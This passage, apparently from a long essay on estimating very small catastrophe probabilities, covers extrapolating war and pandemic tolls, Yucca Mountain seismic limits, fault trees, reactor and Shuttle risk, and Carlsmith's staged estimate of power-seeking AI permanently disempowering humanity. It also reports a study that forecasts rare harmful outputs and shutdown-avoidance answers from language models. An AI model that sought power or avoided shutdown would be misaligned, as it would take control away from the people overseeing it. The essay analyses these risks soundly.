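With H at 8 billion, a toll of a million hardly changes, but 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.9 billion becomes 35 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. They could then fit an unlimited power-law tail to Z and convert the result back into deaths. The resulting mean, which they called the shadow mean, was considerably larger than the average death toll of the recorded wars. They found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the past 500 years and concluded that a quiet period is weak evidence that war has become less dangerous.

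With a = 0.5 and a starting point of 100,000 deaths, the cap only roughly halves the chance of a near-total catastrophe (more than 7.9 billion deaths), from 1 in 280 to 1 in 590. But the method gives the death of everyone a probability of zero by construction, because that toll lies at infinity on the stretched scale. The method is therefore no use for estimating the probability of extinction, though it can improve an estimate of average deaths.

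The death tolls are also doubtful. Historians long estimated the deaths from one rebellion in China from a fall in the population recorded by tax censuses, but part of that fall may have happened because fewer officials were left to count people. To allow for such errors, Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the analysis with 100,000 sets of tolls drawn at random between historians' low and high estimates. This tests whether the exponent depends on any one historian's figures, but it can't account for true tolls outside the published range or wars that left no record.

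### When the process changes

Fitting one curve to centuries of data assumes that the same process produced all the events and will produce the next one, which is hard to defend for pandemics. Projecting past population growth into the future makes the same assumption.

The argument that natural pandemics pose little extreme risk relies largely on how rare extreme ones have been in history. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) objects that the historical record is less complete and less relevant than this argument assumes, because selection effects bias it and the causes of the risk have changed over time. He concludes that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses or the record suggest, and he questions the practice of giving them less attention than engineered ones.

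Some epidemics have nearly destroyed whole populations without standing out in a list of world death tolls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America, lost 98% of their population to diseases from Europe. This would be a small event on a curve fitted to total deaths. The 98% might matter more for studying extinction, although such populations often faced several new diseases at once and had no immunity to them.

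Conditions have also changed in ways that lower the risk. The Center for Global Development (2023) published simulations in which a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance each year, and warned of substantial uncertainty in the heavy tail. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), from a research project at the University of Leeds, criticises predictions of pandemic deaths for relying heavily on data from before antibiotics and for extending them to pandemics larger than any in modern history. Older data make the sample larger but less relevant. Because travel has increased the risk and medicine has reduced it, it isn't obvious whether the resulting estimates are too high or too low.

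### Earthquakes at Yucca Mountain

Engineers extended a well-supported curve far past its data when they planned an underground repository for highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site chosen by the US government. *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004) explains that the regulations required planners to consider earthquake shaking with a yearly probability as low as 10^-8, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance over the repository's lifetime of 10,000 years.

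Several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts completed a three-year seismic hazard study of the site in 1998. When others later extended it to these probabilities, the results were startling, according to Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013) in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*. Acceleration is given here in multiples of gravity, g.

| Yearly probability | Peak ground acceleration | Peak ground velocity |
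|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 g | 3 metres per second |
| 10^-7 | 6 g | 6.5 metres per second |
| 10^-8 | 11 g | 13 metres per second |

No instrument had ever recorded an earthquake with shaking at the upper end of this range, and most qualified seismologists thought it physically impossible.

The study multiplied the yearly probability of an earthquake by the probability that the earthquake shakes the site that hard. Large earthquakes on the main nearby faults happen about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years, so a yearly probability of 10^-8 means the strongest shaking in 1,000 or 2,000 such earthquakes. This makes the figure less absurd than it seems when expressed as one event in 100 million years, at a mountain only about 10 million years old. The study described the variation in shaking with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has no upper limit. The calculated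 shaking therefore became more violent the further analysts went into the tail, regardless of how much shaking rock could transmit.

In 2003 the US Department of Energy set up a committee to investigate, and the department later funded a five-year, $5 million research programme. One approach was to calculate a physical limit. Andrews, in *Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion*, began with two constraints: the most stress a fault can release and the strength of the rock the waves pass through. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, then simulated an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the closest major fault. It moved the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice the largest known movement from an earthquake of that type.

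Even this earthquake produced a horizontal velocity of only 3.6 metres per second at the repository. The hazard study's average estimate exceeded that at yearly probabilities below 10^-6, so its horizontal figures in that range described shaking that could not happen. The vertical limit of 5.7 metres per second was less useful because it was higher than anything the study predicted at yearly probabilities down to 10^-8.

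Geologists can use old, fragile rocks to learn which physically possible ground motions haven't happened. On the mountain's west face, they found about 100 precariously balanced rocks that strong shaking would have toppled. They measured the shapes of several, simulated how much shaking each could survive, and used the effects of cosmic rays to estimate how long the surfaces had been exposed. The rock inside the mountain provided a longer record. It contains cavities left by volcanic gas nearly 13 million years ago. Strong shaking would have cracked or crushed these cavities, but geologists found no such damage.

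Hanks and colleagues used the reasoning behind the rule of three to turn these observations into limits. For the weaker of two models of the cavity-filled rock, the hazard study implied a 4.5 × 10^-6 yearly probability of damaging shaking, or an average of 54 damaging events over 12 million years. The upper limit under the rule is three, so the hazard curve was at least 18 times too high at that level of shaking. The stronger model gave a factor of 2.7. For the balanced rocks and stacks, the factors ranged from about 5 to 39.

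The balanced rocks are harder to interpret than the cavities because erosion makes a rock more precarious over time. A rock exposed for 70,000 years may have been easy to topple for only part of that period. If the rocks became fragile only 15,000 years ago, the minimum age suggested by the coating on their surfaces, they don't contradict the study. Geologists also can't find the rocks that fell, so survivorship bias is a problem again. It is less serious than for human history because strong shaking would have hit every rock on the slope at once.

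For comparison, underground nuclear tests elsewhere in Nevada had produced shaking of 5 to 10 g nearby, which shattered cliffs and covered the slopes with boulders. Boulders can survive at Yucca Mountain for hundreds of thousands of years, but its west face has fewer than ordinary erosion would be expected to leave.

The committee concluded that the 1998 study had overstated the hazard, even at yearly probabilities as high as 1 in 1,000. At the higher probabilities, this was mainly because the study's equations predicted stronger typical shaking than newer ones did. At the lower probabilities, the assumed spread around typical shaking also contributed. The committee rejected cutting off the distribution two or three standard deviations from its centre, because it knew of no analysis that justified a cut there. It could defend a limit based on the strength of rock, which does not depend on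 the shape of the distribution.

### A forecast that could be checked

Sometimes researchers can collect the larger sample and check the extrapolation against it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with AI models that generate text. A company may test such a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions, so the test can easily miss failures rarer than one in a thousand.

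A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, and researchers can often calculate that probability without waiting for the model to answer. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability p of a harmful output and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggested that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger one.

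To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a lognormal curve fitted to the whole sample. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so a user could not rely on any single forecast even though most were close.

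The choice of curve mattered even more when the researchers predicted how often queries would have a high chance of producing a harmful keyword. Their straight-line method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the lognormal by 3.3 to 4. The lognormal also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The lognormal's tail was too light here but too heavy at Yucca Mountain, so a curve that is cautious in one subject isn't necessarily cautious in another.

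Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. Their predictions from 1,000 queries to up to 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. But they had to reuse queries beyond 100,000, so the largest tests contained no new extremes. In a separate experiment, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions about its role. The average error for the worst case was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, partly because many of the probabilities were already high.

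None of the tests went beyond three orders of magnitude, but real use can involve billions of queries. The test queries also came from the same source as the sample, whereas people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it fails. The researchers expected the line could be extended further but had no data to show it.

The researchers could check their forecasts because they could produce the larger sample themselves, split it in many ways and repeat the test. They also had a measurement for every query, including those that produced nothing harmful. Someone estimating the probability of extinction has only one history, no larger sample to check the forecast against, and few near misses whose probability anyone can calculate.

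Even a short extrapolation can be unreliable if the extreme events don't follow the same curve as the common ones. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and the world's population of 8 billion is only 160 times as many. With an exponent of 0.5, a pandemic that killed everyone would be about 13 times rarer than one as deadly as that influenza, a much smaller step than the ones in the language-model tests. But those tests drew both samples from the same source, and nobody knows whether a disease that kills 50 million people and one that kills everyone follow the same curve.

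An analyst can test part of the extrapolation by hiding the largest events on record, fitting the curve to the rest and checking whether it predicts the hidden ones. For example, a curve fitted to wars before 1914 should give a reasonable probability to two world wars in the following decades. If it fails, there is little reason to extend it to extinction, and even if it passes, it has been tested only up to the size of the largest war so far.

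Beyond that point, an estimate needs evidence about what would stop an event from growing, such as the strength of rock, which limits the size of an earthquake. For a pandemic, the obstacles include remote populations, people with genetic resistance, and medical countermeasures. These are much harder to measure than the strength of rock, and someone designing a disease might try to overcome them.

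## Multiplying many uncertain steps

When there are no smaller events from which to extend a curve, an analyst can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. There may be records of the individual steps even if the whole sequence has never happened. For example, pumps and valves fail every year at power plants that have never had a serious accident.

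Multiplying a few moderate probabilities quickly produces a tiny one. If each step has a 10% chance, six steps give one in a million and nine give one in a billion, although nobody has had to judge a probability below 10%. The product can be wrong by several orders of magnitude even when every factor looks reasonable.

### Fault trees

Engineers usually draw the steps as a tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard kinds. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works.

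Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once in 100 years and has two backup pumps. A pump fails to start if its motor fails or its valve sticks, and each of those happens 1 time in 2,000. Either fault is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which gives 1 in 1,000 for each pump. (Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.) The plant overheats only if the main cooling and both pumps fail, so the analyst joins these with an AND gate and multiplies:

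1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

The exact rule for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. The calculation above used the second pump's ordinary failure rate instead, which is correct only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely.

### When safeguards fail together

Two pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000 fail together 1 time in a million only if no single cause can disable both. If 1 in 100 of each pump's failures comes from a shared cause, such as a flooded room or a mechanic's mistake on both pumps, they fail together about 11 times in a million. If 1 in 10 does, they fail together about 100 times in a million.

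Adding more pumps hardly helps. With a third pump, the simple calculation gives a one in a billion chance that all of them fail. But if the shared cause that accounts for one failure in a hundred disables all three, the true figure stays at about 10 in a million, 10,000 times higher. Testing the pumps one at a time won't reveal the problem, and joint failures may be too rare to appear in tests of the whole system, as Butler and Finelli showed for software.

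In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several safety systems that were meant to back each other up. Operators kept the reactor cool by other means. An analyst who had multiplied the systems' separate failure rates would have put the chance of losing them all at once at practically zero.

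### How errors build up

Suppose an analyst multiplies ten factors and is unsure of each by half an order of magnitude (one standard deviation), or roughly a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors:

0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 orders of magnitude

The 95% range then extends about a factor of 1,000 either side of the central estimate. If the central estimate is one in a billion, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from one in a trillion to one in a million.

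If the errors are lognormal, the mean of the product is about 750 times its median. Each factor's mean is only 1.9 times its median, but 1.9 multiplied by itself ten times comes to several hundred. An analyst who enters a median at every step and gets one in a billion should therefore tell a decision-maker that the probability is about one in 1.3 million. An analyst who enters means gets the right answer directly, provided the errors are independent. (Because a probability can't exceed one, the approximation works only when the factors are well below one.)

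The errors are often correlated, because the same person makes all the estimates from the same view of the world. If the errors in every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in the product rises from 1.6 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. A consistent bias doesn't cancel, so someone who sets each of ten factors at half its correct value gets a product about a thousand times too small.

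### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

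The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group approved of the general method but said it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because the team had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk, so the trees were useful for finding weaknesses whether or not the total was right.

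The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, about one core should have melted. Five melted in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the three cores at Fukushima melted because one tsunami flooded the plant's backup power supplies. Counting three accidents instead of five cores raises the chance to about 8%.

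Even that comparison is harsh on the study, which examined American reactors and not the Chernobyl design. In the United States, one core has partly melted in close to 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one such accident in that time. The estimate was probably too low, but the record doesn't show that it was wrong by orders of magnitude. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for many of the components, and the overall probability was high enough to test against a few decades of reactor operation. The study's much smaller probabilities, for accidents that kill thousands of people soon afterwards, were calculated by multiplying in further steps and remain untested.

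### The Space Shuttle

If an analyst is slightly too pessimistic about every component, multiplying the estimates can make a feasible mission look hopeless. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), a numerical analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely below 5%. Astronauts then landed on six of seven attempts, and all seven crews came home.

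For the Shuttle, the error went the other way. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came mostly from working engineers, and the lowest came from management. Feynman noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

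Feynman started from the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and a little under 1 in 100 was achievable with special care. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

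Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half, so engineers were evidently fixing faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At about 500 seconds per mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise for each engine on each flight, not counting faults engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300 and management 1 in 100,000.

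The Space Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The table shows how likely at least two losses would have been under various estimates of the risk per flight. Two of these estimates come from the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. One is a pre-Challenger estimate of 1 in 10,000, as recalled by a NASA director, and the other is a contractor's estimate made just after the accident.

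| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Source of the estimate | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Management, according to Feynman | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | NASA director's recollection | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers, according to Feynman | 39% |
| 1 in 78 | Contractor, after Challenger | 52% |

The engineers' figure fits the whole record well, but it was probably too low for the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of hindsight to estimate the risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped sharply only after engineers had learned from the accidents what to fix. Overall, it fell by almost a factor of ten. The space history site collectSPACE reported NASA's retrospective figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in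 10 for each of the next 16. Orr (2015) cites Hamlin's analysis for a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

At the press report's retrospective rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one. The chance of losing no more than one at those rates was about 25%, so the rates are plausible but not confirmed. If they are right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

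Risk analyses of new rockets are often optimistic in this way. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely report that launch vehicles have historically failed much more often on their early flights than risk analyses predicted. The analyses typically described a mature vehicle, from which testing and flight experience had removed many faults. A fault tree can include only the failures that analysts know about, which was also the problem in the Boeing battery case.

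### Detailed stories and long lists

People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the first question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland. Breaking a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities is a good way to correct this mistake.

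The remedy can also be overdone. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but the stages should not all have had the same probability. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than he seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 14%.

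Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the blogger jefftk (2016), quotes his explanation. He says that when people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't update it enough, or at all, on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they avoid extreme probabilities, they can make the product as low as they like by listing enough stages, which gives sceptics a motive to list more.

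Yudkowsky's example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In reply, jefftk said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of only one serious route to revival. He admitted that an earlier version had included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He added that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the total. But those businesses can count how many customers complete each step, which nobody can yet do for cryonics or human extinction.

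A long list can also inflate a probability if its items are alternative routes to a disaster instead of steps on one route. With 20 independent routes at 1% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 18%. If a cautious analyst rounds each route's probability up to 3%, that chance becomes 46%.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophe with no precedent, in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

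| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and outperform people at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
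| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Modest changes to several premises can double the final probability. Raising the first and fourth from 65% to 75%, the second from 80% to 92%, and the third and fifth from 40% to 46% is enough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the final probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all six premises had equal probabilities, those results would correspond to 46% and 86% per premise. Two people can therefore find each other's estimates for every premise fairly reasonable and still reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of forty.

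Carlsmith discussed most of the problems with staged estimates himself. He regarded his figure as a lower bound, because AI could cause such a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for this. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions. As reasons the figure might be too high, he noted that the argument described a very specific future and that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

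Readers will find it hardest to check whether Carlsmith raised the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier premises being true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control, and that the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 85% and 70% if they are, and 10%, 45% and 10% if they aren't. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. But anyone who assumes that the third premise is true should now think that control is probably hard, and should raise the fourth to 80%. Assuming the fourth is true as well, they should raise the fifth to 66%. The total then comes to 10% instead of 5%. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether Carlsmith made this mistake, because his 65% and 40% may already include the adjustment.

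### Models of AI risk

More recent work breaks the danger into smaller pieces, some of them measurable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage when it does. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with it. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages instead of a single number.

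Such a simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total, but it can't show whether the experts or the list of steps are right. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm caused by AI to validate such models properly. In their abstract, they describe the methodology as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks, but applying a method to many cases doesn't test its predictions against actual losses. That test may become possible for cybercrime. They point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses don't rise, reviewers will have an obvious reason to re-examine it. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper bound on the risk.

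Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still list validation among the field's open questions. They also doubt that methods from nuclear engineering will transfer easily, because those methods assume that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That is much harder for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. Some simpler models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or nearly so. A Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others, can correct this, but it needs many more estimates. An event that depends on ten others, each of which may or may not happen, can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

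Few experts have time to supply this many numbers, so researchers have begun asking language models for them. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of simulated experts. They acknowledged that the quantities of real interest have no known answers, so they tested the panels on a related task that does, predicting how often AI systems succeed at published cybersecurity exercises. For two commercial models, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average. This is good accuracy for a step with a 40% chance, but for a step whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, overestimating by 5 points would make the estimate about 50 times too high. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of exercises, so a simulation that used those ranges unadjusted could understate its uncertainty.

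### An empty galaxy

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why, if the galaxy has so many stars, nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. Researchers usually estimate how many there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes largely from entering a single number for each factor.

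They illustrate this with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at any one star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. The point estimate for each is the midpoint, 0.1, so the product is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it contains none is

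(1 − 10^-9)^(100,000,000,000) ≈ e^-100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

If all nine factors are 0.1, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and an empty galaxy is extremely unlikely. If each is instead 0.055, well within its range, the expected number falls to about 0.5, and the galaxy would be empty about 60% of the time. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. Using only the point estimates gives a probability more than 42 orders of magnitude lower.

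The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but with the ranges the median is only about 9, because a few draws with thousands of civilisations pull the average up. The chance of a civilisation at a randomly chosen star is one in a billion either way. Using ranges changes the answer for the whole galaxy because all the stars share the same unknown factors. If life is hard to start at one star, it is hard to start at all of them, so the 100 billion stars are not independent chances, just as three pumps in the same room are not independent safeguards if the room floods. But for a single catastrophe, multiplying the averages of independent factors gives the right probability, and adding ranges around those averages doesn't change it.

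Sandberg and colleagues then used the real Drake equation. Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. When the researchers randomly combined published values for each factor, they got a 30% chance that the expected number was below one, which they treated as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When they instead used ranges based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million civilisations but the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone was then 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before they accounted for the fact that we haven't detected any other civilisations.

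Their most uncertain input was how often life begins, to which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They based this partly on a model in which proteins fold by random search, although they acknowledged that real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them. Many biologists might choose a narrower range. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude and everything else unchanged, a rough calculation gives about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, but only about a 1% chance for the observable universe.

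## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ranges allow for doubt about the numbers in a calculation, but not about the calculation itself. A fault tree may lack a branch, a fitted trend may change just beyond the data, or someone may have entered a figure in the wrong units. Ord and colleagues worked out how much such mistakes matter when the stated probability is very small.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

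A standard rule connects the stated probability, which assumes that the argument (A) is sound, to the overall probability of the catastrophe (X):

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The last term covers the cases in which the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid but gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, she thinks the catastrophe is still unlikely, and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. Her overall probability is

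10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, her answer would still be one in a million. It would fall only if the argument became more reliable, or if the catastrophe were shown to be very unlikely even when the argument fails. If the report had given a probability of 10%, the possibility of a flaw would hardly have changed it.

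### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory (T), a model (M) and a calculation (C). To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. She builds a model from the asteroid's position and speed, deciding which other planets to include, and then does the calculation. The theory and model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity is wrong in some details but adequate for most asteroids. If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

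P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate and the other two each have a 99% chance, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

A calculation error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A contractor's software produced results in imperial units, but the NASA software that used them required metric units.

In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. Designers at the Los Alamos laboratory predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb released 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

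Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the rock. Geophysicists have since argued that his answer would have been far too low even if he had accounted for this heat, because he assumed that the interior doesn't circulate, so part of the error came from his model.

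### How often arguments fail

Nobody has counted the serious errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at fields where errors are recorded. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share of papers that are flawed may be even higher.

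Retractions have since become more common. The journal *Nature* counted a record of more than 10,000 in 2023, and found that the rate was already above 1 in 500 papers in 2022. Most of the 2023 retractions came from one publisher that was dealing with fake papers and rigged peer review, so the rise reflects fraud more than honest mistakes.

To estimate how often risk analysts make arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues used hospital records, which suggested that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. They guessed that analysts get about one simple calculation in 1,000 wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. In a much larger check published in 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues used software to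 recompute more than 250,000 results in psychology papers. They reported that half the papers contained at least one inconsistent result, and that one in eight contained an error large enough to cast doubt on a statistical conclusion.

Most of these errors would not affect whether an experiment is judged safe, and a safety report on a famous machine gets more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. But if scrutiny made the report a thousand times more reliable than a paper with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error, the report would still have a one in a million chance of serious error. That is a thousand times higher than the one in a billion chance of disaster it might give.

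### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth, though physicists did not expect such a strangelet to exist. One with a positive charge would be harmless because it would repel nuclei.

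The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so a strangelet made this way could fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit something. At RHIC the two beams meet head-on, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

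They therefore considered natural head-on collisions between cosmic rays. They estimated how often two heavy nuclei collide this way in space, how many slow strangelets would have collected in interstellar gas over 10 billion years, and how many stars formed from that gas would contain one. A strangelet would consume the star and probably make it explode like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, so the chance that a single collision produces a dangerous strangelet had to be below about 10^-19. With 20 billion collisions a year at RHIC, the yearly probability of disaster was below 2 × 10^-9.

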